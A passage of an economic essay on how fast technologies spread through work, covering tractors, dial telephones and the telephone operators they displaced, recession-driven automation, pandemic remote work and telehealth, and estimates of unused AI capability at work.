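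Some farmers probably waited too long. Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, calculated that nearly twice as many Corn Belt farmers should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did. Ownership in the region rose from 25% to 40% during the Great Depression, which Clarke attributes to two New Deal agencies that made investment easier. Low wages and falling incomes should have discouraged buyers then, so the rise is good evidence that financial barriers had held some of them back. Olmstead and Rhode, however, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, point to the technical limits of early tractors, which explain why many farms long kept horses as well. Both explanations can be true, because a tractor could be profitable on a large Corn Belt farm years before it was on a small farm elsewhere.

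A technology can also spread suddenly without earlier neglect. If Sutch is right that hybrid seed was a poor buy before 1937, Iowa's farmers had little to catch up on, yet they still switched almost completely within a few years. They could try it on a few acres and see the result in one season, without changing the rest of the farm. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would have similar advantages.

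### What mechanization did to farm labor

Mechanization went well beyond tractors after the Second World War. USDA's *Specified Farm Equipment for the United States* records grain combines, which cut and thresh in one pass, on 6% of farms in 1945 and 26% in 1959. The share rose partly because many farms without combines disappeared. The number of farms with one nearly tripled, while the total number of farms fell by more than a third.

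Hours of work on American farms barely changed between 1910 and 1930, then fell by 76% between 1930 and 1970, according to Manuelli and Seshadri. That is an average of about 3.5% a year, faster than the roughly 2.5% that retirement alone would remove. The number of full-time-equivalent farm workers fell from 11.67 million in 1910 to 5.97 million in 1960. The number of horses and mules fell even more, from over 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

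The change was hard on farm families, many of whom had to leave both their occupation and their home. But farm jobs disappeared fastest while labor was becoming more expensive. White notes in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that growing manufacturing and service industries absorbed millions of former farm workers. Farm wages doubled in the 1940s, which was one of the reasons farmers bought tractors. Workers displaced by a sudden fall in the price of AI could not count on other employers being short of labor.

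## Telephone operators and automatic switching

When an American city changed to dial telephones, its operators lost most of their work within minutes. Technicians moved the lines from the switchboards to automatic switches, and people then dialed their own local calls. The automatic switch dated from 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, didn't install its first dial phones until 1919 or its last until 1978. For the country as a whole, the change was at least as slow as the spread of electric motors in factories.

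### Why AT&T waited

In the manual system, a lamp on a switchboard lit up when a caller lifted the receiver. An operator asked whom the caller wanted and plugged in a wire to connect them. With automatic switching, turning a dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, the building where an area's lines met. The pulses moved mechanical selectors to the right line.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first such switch. He offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do the dialing. Some small independent companies bought automatic switches, especially for rural exchanges where they could not easily staff a switchboard all night.

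*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to trace the delay. The early switch was also not good enough: when the company tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found little saving and no better service than operators gave. AT&T's engineers first recommended it for large cities in 1917, when they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70% to 80%. The lag was therefore about thirty years from the switch's invention, but only two after AT&T judged it worth using. As with early tractors, the technology was still improving during much of the apparent delay.

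The other obstacle was that almost everything AT&T did depended on operators. The operator who took a call also timed it and wrote the billing ticket. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, which they could not do on a dial with only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, and persuade regulators to approve new prices. Customers needed lessons too. AT&T's *100 years ago* describes a short film from 1936 that cinemas showed in the week before a town changed over.

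Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such connections delay automation. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and printing directories, and each combines a task of its own with one shared task, here switching. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2. Using the same kind of technology for both, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by a further β, because the two fit together. If the cost before any savings is 1, the possible costs are:

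- everything manual: 1 − β
- only switching automated: 1 − α/2
- everything automated: 1 − α − β

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the firm's costs are 0.85 with no automation, 0.90 if it automates only switching, and 0.65 if it automates everything. Automating switching alone therefore raises costs, even if the machine is free. Automating everything saves a lot, but the firm has to pay to change every activity at once, so it may do nothing for years and then change a whole site together.

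Hybrid corn spread faster than automatic switching partly because farmers could plant it without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross see the same difference in AI. Firms quickly adopted it to detect financial fraud, a narrow task that fits into existing work, but have been slower to use it in drug discovery, where many other steps depend on the result.

### Why large exchanges came first

An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. As a city grew, operators had to reach more switchboard positions and pass more calls to one another. AT&T therefore needed more operators per subscriber in big cities, and it worried about running out of qualified young women to hire.

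If the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections, doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the savings from automation. In a small town, the savings could not cover the cost of the equipment. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. AT&T automated service in smaller places as they grew and the equipment improved.

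The table sets the spread of dial service beside census counts of operators in the telephone industry. The last column covers white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mainly hired. (It employed no Black operators until after 1940.)

| Year | Bell telephones on dial | Operators | Young, white, American-born women among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | just begun | 135,000 | 92,000 |
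| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 108,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 42,000 |
| 1978 | 100% | – | – |

The dial share rose by about 3 percentage points a year in both the 1920s and the 1930s. A logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures implies that it took 38 years to go from 10% to 90%. That is probably too long, since the curve would put the 10% mark in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial phones. A little over 30 years is more likely. The Depression slowed investment, and government limits on copper use almost stopped it during the Second World War.

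AT&T was a regulated monopoly with no competitor to push it to automate faster, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay. Regulators let the company charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate, and state-run telephone services took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But none of these services faced much competition, so the comparison can't show how fast rival companies would have automated.

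### A smooth curve made of sudden changes

Lawrence and Lowell, Massachusetts, are mill towns ten miles apart, but Lawrence changed to dial in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939. Worcester, a somewhat larger city nearby, changed in June 1930. AT&T's regional companies made their own decisions about when to switch, and similar places often changed years apart for reasons unrelated to their labor markets.

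The national share of telephones on dial is a weighted sum over cities:

S(t) = Σ wᵢ Aᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is city i's share of all telephones, and Aᵢ(t) jumps from 0 to 1 on the day that city changes over. S(t) is then the share of telephones in cities that have changed over, and how steeply it rises depends only on how widely the dates are spread. The same would hold for tasks that shifted from people to AI at different times.

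The largest cities were an exception because they had many exchanges and converted them one at a time. Dial service began in Chicago in 1923 and did not reach the whole city until 1960, according to Chicago Public Library's *Telephones, 1893-Present*.

The local shocks were equally hard to see in national job figures. The number of operators grew by a third in the 1920s, while AT&T was automating nearly a third of its telephones, because people were making more calls. It then fell by 16% in the 1930s, or less than 2% a year, which is slower than most occupations would shrink through ordinary retirement alone. ETHW's *Telephone Operators* puts the peak of AT&T's operator workforce as late as the 1940s, at more than 350,000, although it may count operators differently from the census. The number of young operators fell by about 60% in the 1930s while the number of older operators rose. This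 resembles the drop in entry-level hiring that some economists now attribute to AI.

### What happened to the operators

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the different dates at which cities switched to dialing to measure how automation affected workers. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of the switch, which local papers nearly always covered because readers had to know when to start dialing. Their main sample is 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. Using the censuses of 1910 to 1940, they compared each city before and after its switch with cities that had not yet switched, allowing for different trends in larger and smaller places.

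The number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50% to 80% after a changeover to automatic switching. This removed about 2% of all jobs held by that group. Many more women lost a chance at the work, because operators came and went quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 10% to 15% of women in the peak cohorts might otherwise have held the job at some point.

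Young women who reached working age after the change were nonetheless about as likely to have a job as before. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties more often found office jobs that paid about as well as operator jobs. Teenagers more often took lower-paid work as waitresses. The employment estimate is imprecise enough that a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, though unlikely, is just within its margin of error.

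Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. For instance, a doctor who could not compete with the company's wages before could now hire someone to write up patient notes. The researchers found no general fall in young women's wages, although they could not have detected a change smaller than about 10% with their data.

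Women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators over ten years. Women are difficult to link from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees that relatives had built on a genealogy website. They compared the operators with neighbors of similar age and family situation who had other jobs, in cities that changed to dial and cities that did not.

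Ten years on, operators whose city had adopted automatic switching were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the change made a move into a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely. Women who had made a career of the job lost the most. The overall effects were limited because many young operators would have left within a few years anyway, usually to marry.

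Telephone customers also paid part of the cost. AT&T did not use its savings to lower prices, and companies often used the expense of the new equipment to justify higher rates.

### How the staggered dates protected workers

Several things reduced the harm to operators, and only some of them depended on cities changing at different times. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, so operators usually had warning. AT&T memos reported staff turnover of up to 40% a year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped replacing permanent staff would lose 64% of them in two years and 78% in three, almost as many as its engineers wanted to cut. The exchange still needed a fully staffed switchboard until the changeover, so companies filled the vacancies with temporary operators.

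Converting exchanges at different times helped operators who could transfer, because a regional company always had vacancies somewhere else while most exchanges were still manual. In 1933 the U.S. Women's Bureau reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them in other cities, and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. The other 27 were apparently not working. Many of the 78 had spent time unemployed or were earning less, so transfers gave only limited protection.

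Operators in cities that adopted automatic switching late gained the most time. Few of the women who worked Lowell's switchboards in 1924 were probably still there in 1939, and girls who left school in between could train for other work. AT&T benefited too, because it could apply what it learned in one city to the next.

### If every city had changed in the same year

Each telephone exchange needed its own equipment, so no company could have converted the whole country in one year. A software company, by contrast, can release a new AI agent everywhere on the same day. We can only estimate roughly what would have happened to operators if every exchange had switched at once.

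In 1920 there were about 135,000 operators. An 80% cut, the top of the engineers' forecast, would have removed 108,000 jobs if made in a single year. With 40% turnover, about 54,000 operators would have left that year anyway, so companies would have had to dismiss about 54,000 more. Few of those could have transferred, because the remaining 27,000 jobs would have produced only about 11,000 vacancies a year. At the actual pace of 3% of the network a year, the same cut displaced about 3,000 operators annually, while turnover opened about 54,000 jobs.

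Advance warning would have mattered as much as timing. If companies had announced a single national switchover date three years ahead, turnover could have absorbed nearly all the job cuts, even with every city switching at once. Career operators would still have lost out, because they were the least likely to leave on their own. Firms that adopt AI agents could in principle give similar notice, but a better model can arrive with only weeks of warning, and turnover would then absorb few of the job losses.

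Whether a simultaneous changeover would have hurt new entrants is less clear. In most cities, young women seem to have found other work without help from other cities, and they might have done so even if every city had switched at once. But employment of young women fell after a changeover in the cities where the Depression was most severe. Because the dates were staggered, only some cities switched in those years, whereas with a single date in 1931 all of them would have switched during a slump.

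Displaced and would-be operators could also move into office work because automatic switching did not affect it. An AI agent that could do an operator's job today could probably do much of a typist's job too, so if many occupations adopted such agents at the same time, workers might lose several of their usual alternatives.

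## Adoption forced by recessions and by the 2020 pandemic

AT&T switched its cities to dial service at different times over almost sixty years, which softened the effect on telephone operators. A recession or a pandemic hits employers everywhere within months and can push many of them at once to adopt technology they had left unused. American firms seem to have replaced routine work faster where the 2007–2009 recession was worst, although researchers have not found the same link between recessions and technology in other rich countries. The pandemic had a much larger and faster effect. Americans worked from home on 7% of paid workdays in 2019 and more than 60% in May 2020, but about two-thirds of that rise later reversed.

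### Routine jobs and recessions

Clerks and assembly workers do much of their work by fixed procedures, which software and machines can take over relatively easily. Such routine jobs, mostly in the middle of the pay scale, have been a shrinking share of American employment for decades. In *The Trend is the Cycle* (2014), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that about nine-tenths of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s happened within a year of a recession, whereas economists had thought the decline was gradual. Other jobs recovered after these recessions, but routine jobs did not.

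Their finding offered an explanation for "jobless recoveries", in which output picks up after a recession but employment lags. According to figures cited in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017), American employment used to grow by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession ended, but has grown by just under 1% in the same period after recessions since 1990.

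But steady technological change could produce the same pattern. Suppose technology removes 1% of routine jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1% in each of eight good years and removes 4% in each of two bad ones. Routine employment is then flat in the good years and falls by 5% in each bad year. The whole decline happens in the bad years and no recovery follows, even though technology removes jobs at the same rate throughout. So the timing of job losses alone cannot show that recessions speed up adoption.

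### Why a slump can make reorganization cheaper

A busy firm loses sales while its staff learn a new system, but a half-idle firm loses very little. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to install and is worth $250,000 over its life, in a boom or a slump. If the disruption costs another $200,000 in lost business during a boom but only $50,000 in a slump, the firm will wait for the slump to install it.

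Layoffs also become easier to justify. A profitable firm that replaces workers with software may damage its reputation and lose people who know the business. When sales collapse, people expect layoffs, and the firm can later leave the posts unfilled. Managers who pursued growth during the boom turn to cutting costs. Some of the least productive firms close, and their customers go to firms with newer methods. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, describe all of these mechanisms but could not tell which mattered most.

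A slump also leaves firms with less money to invest. AT&T slowed its conversion to dial during the Depression, and American factories reorganized around electric motors during the investment boom of the 1920s. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of information technology, like that of other capital, tends to rise and fall with the economy. A recession is therefore more likely to speed up changes that mainly take staff time than changes that need expensive equipment.

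### Job adverts after the 2007–2009 recession

Hershbein and Kahn compared American metropolitan areas that the recession hit hard with areas it hit lightly, to separate its effect from the national trend. They used nearly 100 million online job adverts posted in 381 areas between 2007 and 2015, but had none from 2008 or 2009.

Actual job losses would have been a poor measure of how hard the recession hit, because an area might lose jobs for local reasons, such as people moving away. Hershbein and Kahn instead predicted each area's job growth from the industries it already had:

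predicted growth = Σₖ (industry k's share of local jobs) × (national job growth in industry k)

The size of the shock is the fall in this figure between 2006 and 2009. The main results compare an area at the 90th percentile of the shock with one at the 10th.

In 2007, about a third of job adverts stated an education requirement. By 2010, that share had risen 5.4 percentage points more in hard-hit areas than in lightly hit ones. The gap was still 4.1 points in 2015, so 76% of the effect had lasted. The share requiring experience rose by an extra 5.0 points in hard-hit areas, and 85% of that effect lasted. The shares requiring computer skills and analytical skills each rose by about 2 points more. Detroit and Pittsburgh had similar requirements in 2007, but by 2010 Detroit's requirements for education and experience had risen by nearly 10 points more than Pittsburgh's. They stayed higher through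 2015, although unemployment in both cities had returned to its earlier level.

Employers raised their requirements within the same occupations, so a change in the mix of jobs does not explain the result. Nearly half of the effect came from firms that advertised jobs both before and after the recession, and nearly half came from new advertisers, which required more than the firms that had stopped advertising. Hard-hit areas also began to adopt personal computers faster than other areas, but only after the recession. Firms that invested more in computers and other equipment were more likely to raise their requirements.

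Employers may simply have become choosier because many skilled people were looking for work. Sasser Modestino, Shoag and Ballance argued this in 2016, using a version of the same data in which requirements fell again as the job market improved. Hershbein and Kahn replied that this conclusion relies heavily on a dip in 2012, after which the gap widened again. Their results also barely changed when they allowed for the local supply of skilled workers. The gap's persistence favors their account, but adverts show only what employers asked for, and the link to computers is a correlation.

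The extra 5.4 points were modest next to the national rise. The share of adverts with an education requirement averaged 57% in 2010–2015, up 23 points from 2007, and the study cannot show how much of that national rise the recession caused. Because two years of data are missing, the extra 5.4 points can be dated only to a three-year period, an average of 1.8 points a year. A 10–90 time cannot be calculated without a final level. The lag is equally hard to date, though firms had been buying personal computers for more than twenty years.

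Much of the harm fell on less-educated workers. In routine manual jobs, such as operating factory machines, layoffs rose sharply in the hard-hit areas and employment stayed low. Clerical and sales jobs mostly survived there, with slightly better pay and higher requirements. In 2015, the employment rate for people with no more than a high school diploma, measured against its 2007 level, was still about a percentage point lower in hard-hit areas than in lightly hit ones. Hershbein and Kahn argue that adjustment is harder when these changes are bunched together, because many workers find at the same time that employers no longer want their skills.

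### Weaker evidence from other rich countries

If technology were causing jobless recoveries, other countries where it was replacing routine work should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels studied recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries. In the first year of recovery, GDP grew about 1.1 percentage points more slowly after 1985 than before. Hours worked grew only 0.3 points more slowly, well within the margin of error. Neither industries with more routine work nor those where robots could do more of the work recovered jobs more slowly than they used to.

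The United States was the exception. In US recoveries after 1985, first-year growth in hours worked was lower than in earlier recoveries. The drop was about 2 percentage points larger in an industry one standard deviation more routine than average than it was in the average industry. This is consistent with Jaimovich and Siu's account, but the evidence comes from only three recessions.

These results are strong evidence against a general rule that recessions trigger the adoption of labor-saving technology and lead to jobless recoveries. They do not contradict Hershbein and Kahn, who compared places within one country and studied the skills employers wanted. A bank that replaced ten clerks with ten analysts would have raised its skill requirements without changing its total employment. Graetz and Michaels also found some signs that recessions themselves, rather than recoveries, had become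 worse for workers with mid-level education.

The difference between countries may partly reflect how easily employers can dismiss people. Graetz and Michaels mention the decline of American unions and longer unemployment benefits as possible explanations. If weak unions are the reason, recessions speed up automation mainly where employers are free to use a downturn to replace workers. A market fall that gave firms a reason to replace staff with AI might likewise have a larger effect in the United States than in countries with stronger job protection.

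### The jump in working from home

The tools for remote work were ready before the pandemic. Zoom and Teams for video calls, Dropbox for shared files and Slack for workplace chat did not exist in 2000, but all were in use by 2019. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from almost nothing in 2000 to more than 70% in 2018. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American workers had jobs they could do entirely from home. Yet full days at home made up only 7.2% of paid workdays in 2019, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023).

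In their first survey, in May 2020, the share was 61.5%. It had fallen to 28% by June 2023 and was about 26% in July 2026, as Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, report. The part of the jump that lasted is

(latest − before) / (peak − before) = (26 − 7.2) / (61.5 − 7.2) ≈ 35%

By one estimate, the lasting rise of about 19 percentage points equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace.

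The peak is the least certain of these numbers. Many people who could not do their jobs at home were not working at all in May 2020, so remote workers made up a larger share of those who were. AEI, a think tank in Washington, objects that the surveys used before and after the start of the pandemic are not comparable. It found that working from home rose threefold between 2019 and 2020 in surveys with a consistent method, while the other figures imply an eightfold rise. *Work from Home After the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Bick, Blandin and Mertens, 2020) found that 35.2% of the workforce worked entirely from home in May 2020. That measure leaves out people who split their week, but if the true peak was near 35%, about two-thirds of the jump has lasted. The current level is less disputed. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the differences between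 surveys disappear once the definitions match, and also put the share at about a quarter of workdays.

Working from home grew slowly for decades and by 2019 had reached more than a quarter of its present level. In 2020 it passed its present level within a few months. A 10–90 time would be misleading here because it would include some of the slow growth before 2020 as well as the jump.

### Why it took a pandemic

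Employers could have tried remote work before the pandemic, and some did. But a firm that tried it alone in 2018 learned little about how it would go if customers and suppliers were also working from home, because the usefulness of video meetings depends on how many other people are ready to hold them. Iowa farmers, by contrast, could judge hybrid corn by planting a few acres, since the result did not depend on what their neighbors planted.

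Suppose a firm would save $100,000 a year by dealing with everyone remotely, but equipment, training and support would cost it $40,000 a year. If s is the share of its business partners who are ready to do the same, its yearly gain is

100,000 × s − 40,000

The firm loses $30,000 a year by switching if 10% of its partners are ready, but gains $50,000 if 90% are. Every firm can be right to wait while the others wait, even if all would gain from switching together. AT&T had a similar problem with automatic telephone switching, but it could make all the connected changes itself, whereas no single firm could switch its customers and suppliers.

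Social distancing rules and fear of infection made most of the partners switch to remote work within weeks. Firms and workers had to buy the equipment and learn to use it. They could not recover what they had spent by going back to the office, so when the rules ended, only the running costs counted against remote work. The stigma of working from home had also faded.

Employers learned from the forced trial which jobs could be done remotely. For example, an employer might gain $3,000 a year from remote work in one job out of three and lose $3,000 in each of the other two, with no way to tell in advance which are which. The average result would be a loss of $1,000 per job, so a sensible employer would try none of them. If a pandemic forced the employer to try them all, a third would stay remote afterward and the rest would go back. The real choices were less tidy, but this example explains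 why a useful practice could remain rare, spread suddenly and then partly reverse, even if every employer acted sensibly.

Survey evidence supports this explanation. Most American workers told Barrero and colleagues that they had been more productive at home than they expected. The more their productivity exceeded their expectations, the more days at home their employers planned for them after the pandemic. Countries and regions with longer and stricter lockdowns also had more remote work in 2021 and early 2022, and employers there planned to keep more of it.

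### Doctor visits by video

Regulation did more to hold back telehealth, in which patients see a doctor by video or phone. Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65, used to cover it only for patients in rural areas and for certain providers and services, as KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* explains. Most Medicare patients also had to be at an approved site, such as a clinic, rather than at home. City doctors therefore had little reason to offer video visits to older patients. The government waived these restrictions when the pandemic began.

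FAIR Health, a nonprofit that collects claims from private insurers, found that telehealth made up 0.15% of claim lines (individually billed services) in April 2019 and 13% in April 2020. The share was 5.51% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits*. About 42% of the increase therefore remained.

| Measure | Before | Peak | Latest | Part of the rise that lasted |
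|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workdays at home | 7.2% (2019) | 61.5% (May 2020) | about 26% (July 2026) | 35% |
| Telehealth share of insurance claim lines | 0.15% (April 2019) | 13% (April 2020) | 5.5% (early 2026) | 42% |
| Extra rise in adverts with an education requirement, hard-hit areas | 0 (2007) | 5.4 points (2010) | 4.1 points (2015) | 76% |

Kyles (2026) reports in *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* that 25% of patients in Medicare's main program had at least one telehealth service in both 2023 and 2024, and 23% did in 2025. KFF puts use in traditional Medicare at only about twice its pre-pandemic level, a much smaller increase than in private claims. The choice of baseline may explain some of the difference. The official figures, in CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), begin in January 2020, so they do not include a full pre-pandemic year.

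### What reversed, and why

Telehealth lasted mainly where treatment is mostly conversation. More than 45% of mental health visits were by telehealth in 2021–2023, compared with 3.3% of other visits, according to HealthDay's *Use of telehealth much greater for mental health versus non-mental health conditions* (2026). Other conditions, such as a sore knee, often require an examination in person. Patients and doctors gave up many video visits once they could meet again, so it would have been a mistake before 2020 to count every possible video visit as wasted potential.

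Uncertain rules may also account for some of the reversal, because a clinic that cannot be sure Medicare will pay for video visits in two years has little reason to organize itself around them. Congress has never made Medicare's wider telehealth coverage permanent. The coverage lapsed on October 1, 2025, when the federal government shut down, as Medical Economics (2026) reported. Kyles suggests that the lapse may have contributed to that year's decline. Congress has since extended the coverage to the end of 2027, according to Health Capital Topics' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists*.

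Employers had their own reasons for bringing people back. AEI's *What We're Learning About Work-from-Home and Productivity Growth* cites Barrero and colleagues' finding that fully remote work is associated with about 10% lower productivity than fully in-person work, partly because communication is harder. Many firms compromised by having employees split the week between home and workplace. In the year to August 2026, 26% of full-time employees did so, while 12% were fully remote and 62% always worked on site. People on split weeks often go in from Tuesday to Thursday for meetings and stay home on Monday and Friday for work that needs concentration.

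Workers still want about half a day a week more at home than they get, so some of the remote work that was reversed was useful to some people. Firms in the same industry also came to different conclusions about remote work. In 2022 the share of American job adverts for engineers that allowed some remote work was zero at Tesla, 8% at Ford, 23% at General Motors and 45% at Honda. All four had been near zero in 2019. *Younger Firms and CEOs Allow More Work from Home*, by Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, found that employees of firms founded after 2015 work from home almost twice as often as those of firms founded before 1990. Similarly, new cotton mills in North Carolina adopted electricity more readily than old ones.

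Some of the harm from the jump to remote work fell on people whose jobs could not be done from home, since many of them had no work in the spring of 2020. Owners of office buildings probably bore much of the cost of the lasting change, because firms with fewer people on site need less space.

### Cost pressure and coordination

A recession affects each firm's decision to adopt technology separately. A firm can install software and leave a post unfilled regardless of what its customers do, so the hardest-hit firms move first and overall adoption rises over several years. The pandemic removed barriers that no firm could have removed alone, and use of the technology rose as fast as people could set up their equipment.

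More of the change lasted after the recession than after the pandemic, although the measures are too different for an exact comparison. A likely reason is that firms in a recession could choose what to change and mostly made changes that suited them. In 2020 they had to do almost everything they could remotely, including work that went badly that way.

Cost pressure is the closer parallel for much of today's AI use, because a firm can give its accountants an AI agent without asking its suppliers to adopt one. Coordination matters more where the law requires a human signature, or where one firm's agent has to deal with another firm's systems. A change in the rules or a shared technical standard could increase use suddenly there, as the Medicare waivers did for telehealth.

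Competitive panic could also resemble the pandemic by pushing firms to use AI for work it does badly. Some firms would later go back to people, but this might be harder than reversing remote work was after 2020. Employees sent home in March 2020 usually kept their jobs and could return to the office. A firm that had dismissed its staff would have to hire and train again, and many of its former workers would no longer be available.

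## How much AI capability goes unused at work

Researchers estimate the deployment overhang by comparing the tasks AI could do with the tasks people use it for, because nothing has made employers everywhere try AI as the 2020 pandemic made them try remote work. In March 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI could do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while actual use of its own model, Claude, covered only 33%. Part of that gap comes from how Anthropic measured it, but surveys of workers suggest that a good deal of useful capability goes unused. The overhang has not yet produced a visible shock. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although young people seem to be finding it harder to get jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

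### Anthropic's theoretical and observed exposure

Anthropic started from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. Its theoretical figure uses ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could help someone do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Office and administrative jobs scored 90%, almost as high as computing jobs.

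The observed figure counts only tasks that a model could in theory speed up and that people often bring to Claude for work. In simplified form,

observed exposure = Σᵢ tᵢ wᵢ

where tᵢ is the share of working time that an occupation spends on task i. The weight wᵢ is 1 if Claude does the task with little human involvement, 0.5 if people use Claude as an assistant, and 0 if they rarely use it for the task at all. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the day on data entry that Claude handles alone, 20% on letters that it helps to draft, and the rest on the telephone. Observed exposure is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry workers reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, scored zero.

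The theoretical and observed figures measure different things, so the difference between them is not the size of the overhang. An occupation in which people used Claude as an assistant on every task would score only 50% on the observed measure. A score of 33% could therefore mean that Claude plays a part in anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the work. The observed figure also excludes the use of ChatGPT, Gemini and every other rival.

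Other features of the method make the gap look too small. A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most people in the occupation never use AI for it, so the programmers' 75% does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of all programming. The theoretical ratings are based on the language models of early 2023, which were far weaker than today's. Because those ratings stay fixed while use grows, the comparison can show the gap closing even if unused capability is growing.

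Not everything in the gap between AI's rated capability and its observed use is usable. The ratings give the top score to authorizing drug refills, a task Anthropic never saw Claude perform. A model could probably speed it up, but the law, a pharmacy's software or the need for a human check may prevent that. Other tasks are missing from the observed use because models do them badly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, and that accounting for failures changed its estimates of how exposed different jobs are to AI.

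Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 people who use Claude how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally above the observed figure for their occupation and below the theoretical one. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The work they most often said AI would never be able to do was work that needs judgment and knowledge of the context.

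This is better evidence of an overhang than OpenAI's comparison of heavy and typical users, because it concerns the work rather than the amount of use. But a random sample of workers might well report less, since about 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and all the respondents already used Claude regularly.

### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) matched more than 13,000 AI tools to over 32,000 job skills and estimated that the tools could perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. For computing and technology occupations alone, which the paper calls the visible tip of the iceberg, the figure was 2.2% of all wages, or $211 billion.

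The 11.7% and 2.2% figures are both estimates of what AI could do, not what people use it for. The 2.2% figure is smaller because it covers fewer occupations. It includes programmers who never use AI and excludes accountants who use it all day, so the difference between the two figures does not measure unused capability.

Chopra and colleagues compared the smaller index with actual use of Claude. They sorted the states into three groups by each measure, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times, about twice what chance would produce. This suggests that Claude's users are concentrated in states with many technology jobs, but we can learn little from it about how much accountants or administrators use AI.

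The 11.7% figure could be too high, because Chopra and colleagues assume that a skill AI can perform in one occupation transfers to others, which they describe as an upper bound. It could also be too low, because they counted only commercial products, not the most advanced models, and left out robots.

The index is more useful for showing where a catch-up would be felt. Tennessee's exposure is only 1.3% when counting technology jobs alone, but 11.6% on the full index, close to the national average, because factories and logistics firms also employ administrators and financial staff. Every state has a lot of office work, so office workers displaced by a sudden national catch-up could not count on the transfers to other cities that some of AT&T's operators got.

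### Whether AI improves in jumps or gradually

Both exposure measures rely on judgments about what AI should be able to do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead had people with experience of the work grade what models produced. The researchers wrote about 12,000 specific examples based on more than 6,600 O*NET tasks that involve text. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. The evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 9, and a score of at least 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

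Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that level. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates varied fairly little between fields, from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair jobs.

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave or a rising tide. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, models improve on almost everything at once, but more gradually. To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

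ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

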